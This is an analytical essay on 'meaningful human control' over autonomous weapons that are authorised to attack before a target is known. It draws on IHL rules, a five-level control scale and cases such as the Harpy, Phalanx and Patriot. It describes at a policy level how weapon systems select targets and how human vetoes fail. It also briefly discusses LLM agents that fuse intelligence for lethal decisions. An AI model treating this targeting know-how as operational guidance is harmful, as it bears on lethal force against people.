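# Meaningful human control when a weapon is authorised to attack before any target is known

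## Autonomous weapons, standing authorisations and human control

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The simplest examples, such as contact mines at sea, are old enough that states agreed limits on them in 1907. Governments, lawyers and campaigners now use the phrase "meaningful human control" when they argue about how much control, and what kind, people must keep over a use of force. The argument is hardest to settle when somebody authorises attacks on anything that fits a description and the weapon finds a target hours or days later.

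Suppose a commander expects the enemy to move mobile rocket launchers through an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. Nobody has located a launcher yet. The commander sends out a drone patrol for 72 hours with authority to destroy any launchers in the area, using at most three strikes. Once the patrol is under way, nobody has to approve a strike. On the second night, a drone's sensors detect a vehicle that fits the description, and the drone fires.

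The case is invented but resembles reported practice. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a June 2026 *New Scientist* report that Ukrainian forces conducted a one-off test of fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. The report's source is the chief executive of a Ukrainian drone company. The reported targets were people, and attacking people raises harder legal problems than attacking vehicles.

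### What the commander has authorised

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects and engages (applies force to) targets without human intervention after activation. Activation is the moment after which the weapon can select and engage targets with no further human action. Many states share this definition. It does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers mines and some guns that defend ships against missiles. A missile does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. The classification depends on whether a person or the weapon's own processing determines which object the weapon hits, and when.

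A specific target is one identified object or person, or a group that humans have themselves identified, such as the launcher that a scout photographed behind a barn this morning. "Mobile rocket launchers" is a class of targets, within which the weapon finds and selects individual objects. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection in military doctrine as a multi-stage process in which people apply operational, legal and other criteria to narrow a pool of candidates. On that description, the commander in the invented case has done much of the narrowing by authorising attacks only on launchers, in this area, during these three days. The drone carries out the last step, selecting the individual launchers to attack.

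The drone recognises a launcher by its target profile, the sensor pattern that it treats as a sign that an object belongs to the class. This profile might combine the outline of a long vehicle, the heat of its engine and the shape of its tubes. Article 36, a British campaign group, calls such profiles "proxy data" in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017). The term is apt because a profile never matches its class exactly. The drone may mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, or miss a launcher under netting. In an example from the ICRC, civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger a weapon meant for similar trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over.

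The commander's order is a standing authorisation. It is given before anyone has found a particular target, and it lets a weapon attack anything that fits a description, within stated limits. An order to bomb a known bridge at dawn is also given in advance, but its target has already been chosen. Under a standing authorisation, the people who plan the attack do not specify exactly when and where force will be used, as Article 36 notes in *Targeting people* (2019). They set only the outer limits, which here allow from zero to three strikes, anywhere in 400 square kilometres, at any time over three days.

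This goes well beyond how armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons today. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, and in most cases only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The patrol is similar in that its target, a rocket launcher, is as plainly military as a radar. But the drones move, the order does not require anyone to watch them, and an area of that size will seldom be empty of civilians.

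### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Three rules of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, bear directly on the order. Their main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also regards them as customary law.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel meets the first condition only while troops are using it. A rocket launcher meets it by nature, which makes the invented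 case a favourable one for an advance order. The ICRC wants tight treaty limits on autonomous weapons but would still permit their use against objects of this kind. Whether a launcher meets the second condition can change over time. One that another unit wrecked on the first day may still match the target profile on the third, when destroying it would gain nothing.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has no formula for "excessive" and must judge it beforehand from what can reasonably be foreseen. That judgement depends as much on the surroundings as on the target. Attacking a launcher may be lawful if it stands in an open field but unlawful if it stands in the courtyard of a block of flats. The commander does not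 know, when activating the weapon, what the target's surroundings will be.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps needed to follow the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty to check the target, known as target verification, is especially hard to apply when no target exists yet. The ICRC also maintains that instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues during it.

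The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know which object will trigger a strike. The ICRC therefore concludes that the commander must judge all possible strikes when activating the weapon, covering the whole area and period of its use and every reasonably foreseeable change. It adds that this is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. This is the ICRC's interpretation, and states differ over what the existing rules require. A Modern War Institute article, *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, points out that the law of armed conflict requires weapons and methods to comply with its rules but nowhere explicitly requires human control.

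The meaning of "attack" also matters, because all three rules apply to each attack. If the whole 72-hour patrol is one attack, a single judgement at the start might cover it, but if each strike is a separate attack, the commander must judge each one. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack and holds that each begins when the weapon is activated, so that the human assessment can still come first. The treaties do not settle the question, which was already at issue when campaigners first asked for meaningful human control over "individual attacks".

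### Where the phrase came from

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note on unmanned systems that described something close to the invented case. An unmanned aircraft watches an area, looks for a particular type of target, and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It considered this entirely legal, provided that the controlling system could properly assess the legal principles, though it expected distinction and proportionality to be very hard for a machine to assess. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, nonetheless assured Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control.

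Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) compared the two statements. The group, named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons, argued that a promise of human control meant little until the government explained what that control consisted of. It asked the UK to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

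Article 36 wrote in the paper that somebody will always set certain parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later a minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters of that mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Both accepted that people set the parameters, but they disagreed about how much human control this provided. Article 36's objection bears directly on standing authorisations, because the commander of the drone patrol has only set parameters and started the mission.

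### Why it spread without an agreed meaning

The phrase "meaningful human control" soon came into use in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) traced it to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. Almost anyone can accept both premises, but neither defines how much control is enough.

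Roff and Moyes wrote that proponents of "meaningful human control" had left its particulars open to encourage discussion and agreement. The questions they listed as unsettled included how far a human may be from the act in distance or time. Article 36 itself called the phrase a "placeholder" in 2017 and accepted that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" might replace "meaningful". In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini judged that the phrase still had essentially no content. They wrote that it appealed to diplomats because its constructive ambiguity could bridge opposed positions and because it avoided the intractable dispute over which machines count as autonomous.

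Legal scholars disagree about how much harm the vagueness of "meaningful human control" does. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, saw benefits in an imprecise standard when states must regulate a new technology by consensus, but wanted every interpretation to meet a minimum requirement: human control should add to distinction, proportionality and precautions, and never override them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes "meaningful" as too vague to be of practical use. It notes that for some who want a ban, the word implies a human hand directly on the trigger. On the widest reading, an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier already exercises some of the control. A standing authorisation falls between these extremes, and the phrase alone does not settle whether it meets the standard.

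Official drafts have since moved towards other wording. A JURIST commentary, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), quotes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from an April 2026 text by the chair of the treaty members' expert group. The new wording has not brought the states closer together. In November 2026 their review conference failed to agree a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of the last morning "elaborate" replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states have put off deciding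 whether it will be binding. The ICRC responded by renewing its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

### What control is for

Knowing the purpose of a vague standard makes it easier to apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three purposes of human control from the legal and ethical case against autonomous weapons, and most accounts of control rely on at least one.

The first purpose of human control is to prevent errors. It should work as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on protected people or excessive harm to those nearby. A person who looks at the image before the strike may see that a supposed launcher is a fire engine. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to tests in which image-recognition and similar software made bizarre mistakes that a human operator would easily have caught.

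Human control should also ensure that someone is accountable for an attack. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and with an autonomous weapon each person involved has a defence. The commander believed that only launchers would match the target profile, the developers never chose the area, and the officials who bought the system relied on the developers' tests. A strike may then objectively amount to a war crime for which nobody is criminally liable.

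The remaining purpose is to keep a moral agent behind the decision to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini ground this in human dignity. They argue that the decision to use force against people, including combatants, should be made by another human being, to whom they could at least appeal on the basis of shared humanity. The invented order names vehicles, but launchers have crews, and a strike on a launcher will probably kill its crew. Better sensors would reduce errors but would not address this concern. Even if a drone never mistook a fire engine for a launcher, it would still be unclear whether any person had decided that this crew should die, or only that launchers should be destroyed.

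When commanders sign the order, they can know the target class and profile, the area, the hours and the maximum number of strikes, but not which vehicle a drone will hit or who will be in or beside it. The vehicle may not have entered the area yet. Signing the order is the last decision any human has to make. Can a decision based on that knowledge still guard against error, leave someone to answer for the result, and count as a person's decision to kill?

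## How the human role changes from approving a strike to authorising one in advance

The commander could have kept more of the decision. The same drones, searching the same 400 square kilometres, could have sent an operator a picture of each suspected launcher and waited for permission to fire, or fired by themselves while an operator watched, ready to stop them. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini place such arrangements on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They use it to argue that a person should normally choose the target, with lower levels of control allowed only as agreed exceptions.

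At L1, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At L2, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At L3, the program selects a target, but a person must approve the attack first. At L4, the program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it. At L5, the program selects and attacks targets using goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission, and nobody takes any further part. People usually describe the human as "in the loop" at L1 to L3, "on the loop" at L4 and "off the loop" at L5.

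| Level | What the person decides | What the person can see | Time to act | Chance to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: person selects and attacks | Which vehicle to attack, if any | Whatever images and reports the person looks for | As long as the vehicle stays within reach | Until launch; afterwards only if the weapon accepts an abort command |
| L2: program suggests, person chooses | Which of the listed vehicles to attack, if any | The listed vehicles and the data on display | As long as the vehicles stay within reach | Until launch; afterwards only if the weapon accepts an abort command |
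| L3: program selects, person approves | Yes or no to one vehicle | That vehicle and the data on display | Until the vehicle leaves; if time runs out, no strike | Until launch; afterwards only if the weapon accepts an abort command |
| L4: program attacks, person can stop it | Whether to stop an attack already under way | The attack as it develops, while the link works | From detection to impact, perhaps seconds; if time runs out, the strike goes ahead | Until the weapon no longer accepts an abort command |
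| L5: program attacks on goals set earlier | The description, area, period and number of strikes | Forecasts and test results, but no particular vehicle | All the planning time, and none after activation | Only before activation |

### What each step gives up

From L1 to L2, the person stops searching for targets and instead chooses from the program's list, which will not include a launcher that the program overlooked. The person can still compare candidates, and may pick a launcher in an open field over one beside a block of flats. At L3 the person can no longer compare candidates, because the program proposes one vehicle and the person answers yes or no.

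The person at L3 still judges a concrete object, but how well they can do so depends on what the screen shows. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask designers to make the system present its data in a form people can understand (interpretability) and give its reasons for proposing an attack (explainability). A red box labelled "launcher" gives an operator very little basis for disagreement. An enlarged image that marks the supposed launch tubes gives the operator a reason to look again, and perhaps to notice that they are drainpipes. Crews also need training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate with the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement by the United States delegation to the UN expert group that makes the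 same point as Roff and Moyes about merely pressing a button.

Between L3 and L4, the operator goes from approving each strike to having only a veto. The operator may have the same screen, the same picture and the same ten seconds, but the drone now fires if they do nothing. Suppose the operator is dealing with another drone when the vehicle appears. If the drone needs approval, it holds its fire and a launcher may escape. If the operator has only a veto, the drone fires, and if it has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, it may kill the driver.

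The usefulness of a veto also depends on how much time the operator has to use it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a report on drones that circle over an area and crash into their targets, calls Sharkey's version of this level a "time-restricted veto". An operator whose drone circles for two minutes before diving can look properly, ask a colleague and change course, but one with two seconds can do little more than react. The veto depends on the radio link as well. If the enemy jams it, a supervised patrol becomes unsupervised in mid-flight, unless the drones are designed to hold fire when they lose contact.

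At L5 nobody can veto the strike, and nobody looks at the vehicle before the weapon attacks it. A supervised weapon also starts from a description that somebody approved, but a person then sees what the weapon has selected. Without supervision, the commander judges only the description. The commander has to estimate how often something that matches it, in this area and over these three days, will not be a launcher, rather than decide whether a particular vehicle is one.

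Suppose that four launchers and 200 lorries cross the area during the patrol, and that the target profile matches 90 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the lorries. On average, it will match 3.6 launchers and two lorries, so more than a third of the matches will be lorries. An operator who approves each strike can reject those lorries one by one, but a commander who authorises strikes in advance can only tighten the profile, shrink the area, shorten the patrol or decline to send the weapon. To choose between these options, the commander needs a fair estimate of the civilian traffic.

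### Defensive weapons under supervision

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, has served with the United States Navy since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Sari writes that the system searches, detects, assesses the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Amoroso and Tamburrini place it at L4 because a person supervises it and can stop it. They place the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells, at the same level for the same reason.

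The supervisor of such a weapon has very little time to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and in that time the crew would have to notice a mistake, understand it and act. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that defence against sudden or massed attacks may require a response faster than human reactions allow. They suggest displays that colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles known projectiles, so that the operator need not read anything. Even so, the crew's most useful decision may be when to switch the automatic mode on. If a friendly helicopter is due to land, they have minutes to decide to switch it off beforehand. During an engagement, the supervisor may have no real chance to veto the first shot, but one who sees the gun fire at the wrong thing can still keep it from firing at the next.

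Patriot, the American ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, shows how small the change from consent to veto can look, because the crew, screens and missiles stay the same. In its semi-automatic mode (L3), the crew must approve each launch. In its automatic mode (L4), the battery fires at whatever its software has classified as a threat unless the crew intervenes. Patriot engages targets much farther away than Phalanx does, so its crew will often have longer to use the veto.

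People using these defensive systems, like those using the launcher patrol, approve a class of targets before any member of it appears. A Phalanx crew turns on the automatic mode without having identified a missile. But the crew are at the scene and know what traffic to expect. The objects the gun is meant to hit are also coming towards the ship, whereas the patrol's drones search for their targets.

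### The Harpy from launch to strike

The best-known weapon that searches for its own targets is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It is a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area, uses sensors to find a target and destroys itself in the attack. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, manufacturers developed the first weapons of this type in the 1980s and early 1990s to attack air defences. The attacker would know that radars were in the area but not exactly where, because crews could move them. In its brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), IAI calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and says it has more than 40 years of operational experience.

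Most of the human work in a Harpy attack comes before launch. People decide which types of hostile air-defence radar the weapon may attack and load a library of those radars' signals. They also set how certain a match must be and mark out the search area. A crew then launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship. In Sari's account, the weapon flies to the search area and circles there until it detects a radar signal, which it compares with its library. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives onto the transmitter and explodes, without anyone confirming the target first. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon automatically breaks off the attack.

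The Harpy's automatic abort cannot replace a human veto because it responds only to the loss of the radar signal. A radar crew can save themselves by switching off, which also suits the attacker, since a silent radar cannot guide missiles. But if a school bus pulls up beside a radar that keeps transmitting, the abort is not triggered, because the Harpy's seeker detects only radar emissions and cannot see the bus.

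The crew need not know where any radar is. IAI advertises launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The crew also don't know when the weapon will strike. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, another vendor's page, gives missions of up to nine hours, while a 2021 article that Sari quotes gives 2.5 hours of searching. The figures may describe different versions, or one may cover the whole mission and the other only the search. On either figure, people and vehicles have plenty of time to move after the last human decision and before the explosion.

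The Harpy therefore sits at L5, but it is one of the easier weapons to judge at that level. As Sari notes, the signal the weapon uses to recognise its target is also the feature that defines the target class, so a match applies the human description quite directly. People and the machine still share the task of verifying the target. The drones in the launcher patrol rely on looser evidence, since their target profile matches launchers only roughly.

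### Munitions that can sit at several levels

Weapons with automatic target recognition use the same sort of evidence as the patrol. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, compares its camera images with target characteristics that its software has learned in advance. Sari reports that in the standard procedure, the pilot picks a type of target during the flight and allocates a particular target to each weapon. The bomb then homes in on it autonomously or under human supervision. Rafael has left it to the customer's policy and rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another one. The company has also mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. A bomb allowed to attack another target could select and hit one that the pilot had not chosen.

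The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has a camera and an infrared sensor as well as a radar seeker. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search for and attack on stationary and moving targets "of all types". IAI also markets the weapon as both "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). Janes, a defence publisher, quotes a company statement that operators keep control up to the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. An army that buys a Mini Harpy still has to decide how much control its operators will have. The sales literature allows for operators who choose the target themselves, watch with a veto, or leave the weapon to search unaided.

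A modification to the British Brimstone missile gave its operator more control. One version worked only in an autonomous mode, searching for targets inside an area the operator had marked out, known as a kill box. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that this did not fit the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification, and the manufacturer added laser guidance so that a person could pick the target. The missile now has both modes, so the L1 to L5 scale classifies how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself.

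### Whether the target is known, and how much the order covers

"Off the loop" usually means that nobody approves or supervises a strike when it happens. The term doesn't specify whether somebody identified the target beforehand, or whether the authorisation covers one strike the same afternoon or any number of strikes over a month.

The American High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, homes in on radar signals as the Harpy does. Ordinarily, an aircrew has already found a particular radar and fires the missile at it. Nobody needs to do anything more after launch, but people chose the target, and the seeker only improves the missile's aim. Firlej and Taeihagh separate a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and point out that a guided munition can move and detonate autonomously even though its targeting is not autonomous. Sari adds that the distinction can become less clear.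 If the crew widen the settings so that a missile of this kind may attack any radar of a certain type within a search area, it starts to resemble a Harpy.

An operator can also identify a group of targets without assigning a missile to each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini class as L1 an attack in which an operator fires several missiles together at a line of enemy tanks, because the operator has already identified that line. The missiles coordinate in flight so that no two hit the same tank, and no person decides which missile hits which. Their borderline case is a Brimstone missile searching a kill box. The missile cannot loiter, so the operator must already be convinced that the box contains valid targets to avoid wasting the shot, but the missile determines which of them to attack.

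The authorisation to launch one Harpy is narrow, even though no target has been identified. The weapon can strike at most once, because it destroys itself, and its fuel limits how long it can search. Crews can widen the authorisation by launching more Harpys. Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV* describes a system designed to operate several aircraft together to cover a target area. One order to launch ten Harpys permits up to ten strikes, all before the fuel runs out.

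Suppose that the commander of the launcher patrol changes the order so that, until further notice, any drone from the base may destroy any launcher in the area. Ground crews refuel and rearm the drones and send them out again each night, and nobody asks for a new decision. The class of targets and the profile are unchanged, but running out of fuel or ammunition no longer ends the authority. It lasts until somebody revokes it, and by then the commander who signed it may have moved to another post. The original order, limited to 72 hours and three strikes, is more open-ended than a single Harpy search but less so than this one.

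The breadth of an order does not depend on whether anyone has identified the target. A commander could order crews to destroy a particular bridge, and to destroy it again whenever the enemy repairs it during the next month. The target is specific, but the order authorises many strikes over a long time. This also raises doubts, because refugees may be using the bridge three weeks later. A missile sent into a small kill box for half a minute has no identified target, but there is very little time in which anything could change.

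Each of these features affects a different part of the human decision. If people have identified the target, someone has at least judged that particular object, even if the judgement was wrong or is now out of date. The breadth of the authorisation determines how far events can diverge from what the commander expected and how often a mistake can be repeated. If a target profile for launchers also matches fire engines, a weapon that strikes once can destroy one fire engine, but an order covering many missions carries the same risk on every patrol until someone notices the flaw. The patrol's cap of three strikes limits the damage but does not make any single strike better informed.

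### What "in the loop" leaves out

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not used consistently. A person is usually said to be in the loop if the weapon needs their approval to attack. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* describes that person as on the loop, along with someone who has only a brief chance to veto an attack. A government that promises to keep humans "on the loop" could therefore mean either arrangement. If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one subject only to a veto will.

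Agreed labels would not solve the whole problem. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that policies should specify the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) summarises these as why people want a human involved, what kind of involvement they seek, and what exactly a policy is meant to govern (not what the weapon hits).

Where the human should be in the process depends on the purpose of human control, and *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) lists five purposes. For safety and precision, the human should be wherever the fewest mistakes result, which only evidence can show. A human at the end of the process might even make things worse if the decision has to be made too quickly. Responsibility allows more freedom, because an institution could assign it in advance to a commander, or the law could hold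 the system's owner strictly liable, as long as the assignment is clear. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to be the final link before a death. Democratic engagement and consent require that those affected can understand and challenge a decision, which makes more sense for parole than for a rocket crew under attack. Institutional stability may need only the appearance of control, if that is enough to maintain trust.

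The same arrangement can therefore meet one demand for human control and fail another. A named commander who accepts liability for the launcher patrol might satisfy a demand for responsibility, even though no human makes the final decision in any death it causes. An operator who approves every strike in half a second formally makes that decision, but may catch no errors. The army and its critics could both be right to call the operator "in the loop" and still disagree about whether anything of value had been preserved.

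The type of involvement can vary just as much. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, mentions control, judgement, deliberation and the preservation of human intent or values. The half-second approver has control, because the weapon will not fire without the click, but exercises hardly any judgement. The commander who spends a week on a standing authorisation may deliberate carefully yet have no control once the drones are flying. Firlej and Taeihagh similarly distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine to perform. The scale from L1 to L5 measures only direct control, so months of testing could make the launcher patrol much more reliable without changing its L5 rating.

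A policy that governs only the final approval of a strike may miss the step that mattered most. Davidovic considers agents built on large language models that would combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture for a commander. Such an agent would decide which reports to trust, when to task another sensor and when to ask a human. An operator might still approve each strike, but the agent's work would largely explain why one vehicle and not another appeared on the screen. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. Davidovic argues that, by this standard, militaries cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions.

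One objection is that people also exercise judgement when they design and test a system. Davidovic agrees that humans need not decide at every step, but replies that judgement exercised too far from the outcome no longer serves its purposes. How far is too far remains an open question, which Davidovic considers one of the most important in the debate.

The same minimum can be applied to simpler weapons. When a Harpy destroys a radar, human choices explain most of what happened, because people had listed the signal the radar was sending and marked out the area it was in. The commander's order likewise explains why drones were attacking launchers in those 400 square kilometres during those three days. It explains much less about why they killed this crew, at this spot, with these people nearby. That depended largely on which vehicle happened to pass under a drone on the second night.

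## The view that a human must choose each target

Some lawyers and campaigners hold that people control a use of force only if someone judges the particular person or object it will hit. They think no description of permitted targets can replace that judgement, so they reject a standing authorisation whatever limits the commander adds. They give several arguments, some of which support only a weaker requirement.

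### Deciding on a death in advance

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the best-known version of the dignity argument. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he asks whether machines can select targets as lawfully as soldiers do, and argues that even if they can, they should not have the power of life and death over people. His argument therefore applies even to a weapon that never hits an unlawful target.

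Whoever activates such a weapon decides to kill in advance, on the basis of hypothetical situations. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature orders judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers who would accept a death sentence from a judge who had considered the case think a mandatory one violates the right to life. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the people on board. Heyns objects to that law for the same reason he objects to the mandatory death penalty, which is that legislators had decided beforehand that a category of people could be killed. A commander who activates the weapon similarly decides to kill the crew of any vehicle that matches the target profile, before anyone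 knows of such a crew.

Heyns holds that somebody in the process must conclude that force is necessary "in this particular case", though he does not ask for fresh deliberation before every shot. The patrol's commander cannot reach that conclusion, because no target is known when the attack is authorised.

An advance decision also removes the chance of mercy. Soldiers sometimes hold back from attacks they consider lawful but awful. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their argument on such cases. They point out that earlier dignity arguments do not make clear how a soldier's decision differs morally from that of people who programme and deploy a weapon to attack only lawful targets. They answer that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful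 targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always decline to fire. They cite George Orwell's account of refraining from shooting an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, partly because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, which nobody drafting an order the day before would have thought to make an exception for.

Soldiers can also kill out of fear or revenge, which weakens any argument from compassion. In response, Shany and Shereshevsky defend the choice itself, whatever the motive for it. They accept that a large reduction in suffering might outweigh the loss of choice. Heyns is less willing to accept this. Human rights lawyers reject torture even where it might save lives, and Heyns thinks they should treat machine killing the same way.

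These arguments count against the patrol as ordered, because nobody is watching when the drone fires, but they do not show that a human must choose the target. Orwell needed to see the man and be able to hold fire, and a supervisor with a clear view of the target and a usable veto can do both. Shany and Shereshevsky accept a human "on the loop" as meaningful control. Heyns can also imagine control being meaningful when people only programme the weapon and keep a real power to override it.

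### Discretion in the individual case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, start from the duties of the state. They find the usual debate unsatisfying because one side judges autonomous weapons by their results and the other objects to them whatever the results. They argue that a state fighting a modern war is using its executive power on individual people, so the basic principles of administrative law, the law that governs how officials use their powers, should apply. An earlier version, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), explains that this comparison has become more plausible because most wars now involve non-state groups and the violence has no clear limits in space or time.

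They rely most on the duty to exercise proper discretion. In many legal systems, an official who allocates public housing may follow guidelines but may not refuse to consider an unusual case. By analogy, the commander may issue a general instruction to destroy launchers, but someone must still consider whether to destroy each one. A drone that checks only the target profile cannot take into account, for example, that a launcher's crew have abandoned it or that a ceasefire begins in an hour. This argument could also cover attacks on property, since administrative law protects people's property as well as their lives.

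The comparison with housing is limited, though, because an enemy soldier has no right to an individual hearing before an attack. Police may use lethal force only against an individual who poses an immediate threat, but Heyns concedes that military commanders may target people by category, based on status or conduct. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* also distinguishes the duty to "individuate" force under human rights law from the scope for "categorical killing" under the law of armed conflict.

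Soldiers also act on orders, which exist partly so that soldiers need not decide everything afresh. The philosopher Joseph Raz described an order as a reason that rules out acting on certain other reasons. A gunner told to fire at a bridge is not supposed to reconsider whether the bridge is worth destroying. A defender of Lieblich and Benvenisti can reply that soldiers must still refuse plainly unlawful orders and stop an attack if they learn that the target is unlawful. That reply is sound, but it establishes a duty to stop, which a supervisor with a veto could also fulfil.

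### Three roles and a default rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini require a person to choose the target in most cases. They turn the three purposes of control into roles that people must fill together: a "fail-safe actor" who guards against errors, an "accountability attractor" who can be held criminally liable, and a "moral agency enactor" who makes the decisions affecting people's lives and property.

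The human's role as a fail-safe matters even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because it may make different ones, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich.

On accountability, supporters of this view draw on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's account of control. A commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and withholding the order would prevent it. But it is hard to know in advance whether the situation will be similar. If refugees start using a road the day after a commander authorises attacks there, the commander can say that nobody foresaw it. An operator who picked out a vehicle on a screen that also showed the refugees has a much weaker excuse.

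Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude from these roles that, by default, every weapon must operate at L1 or L2, where a person chooses the target, unless states have agreed on an exception. Each exception would specify the weapon's task and type of target, the surroundings, and how the weapon works. They suggest allowing supervision with a veto only for purely defensive weapons used against objects such as incoming missiles. Approval of the program's choice (L3) could be enough for targets that people picked during planning, when the operator need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed, and for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. They would move weapons that loiter, learn or operate in a swarm back towards L1 and L2.

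The default is stricter than the arguments about dignity and discretion require, because at L3 a person already judges the particular vehicle and can refuse to attack it. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the stricter default as a precaution, given these weapons' uncertain behaviour. Someone who agrees with them about the three roles could therefore think L3 sufficient, if operators had the time and information to use it properly.

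The rule also depends on states agreeing to exceptions, and they have not yet even agreed to negotiate. A government that adopted the default alone would have no agreed exception for Phalanx or Iron Dome, although Amoroso and Tamburrini consider supervised use of both acceptable.

### Why attacks on people are the clearest case

Many campaigners insist on human choice mainly when the target is a person. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called on states to return urgently to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. *The machines must not choose who dies*, published on the same blog in August 2026, also called for a ban on weapons designed to target people, with strict limits on the rest. It warned that automated force would do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

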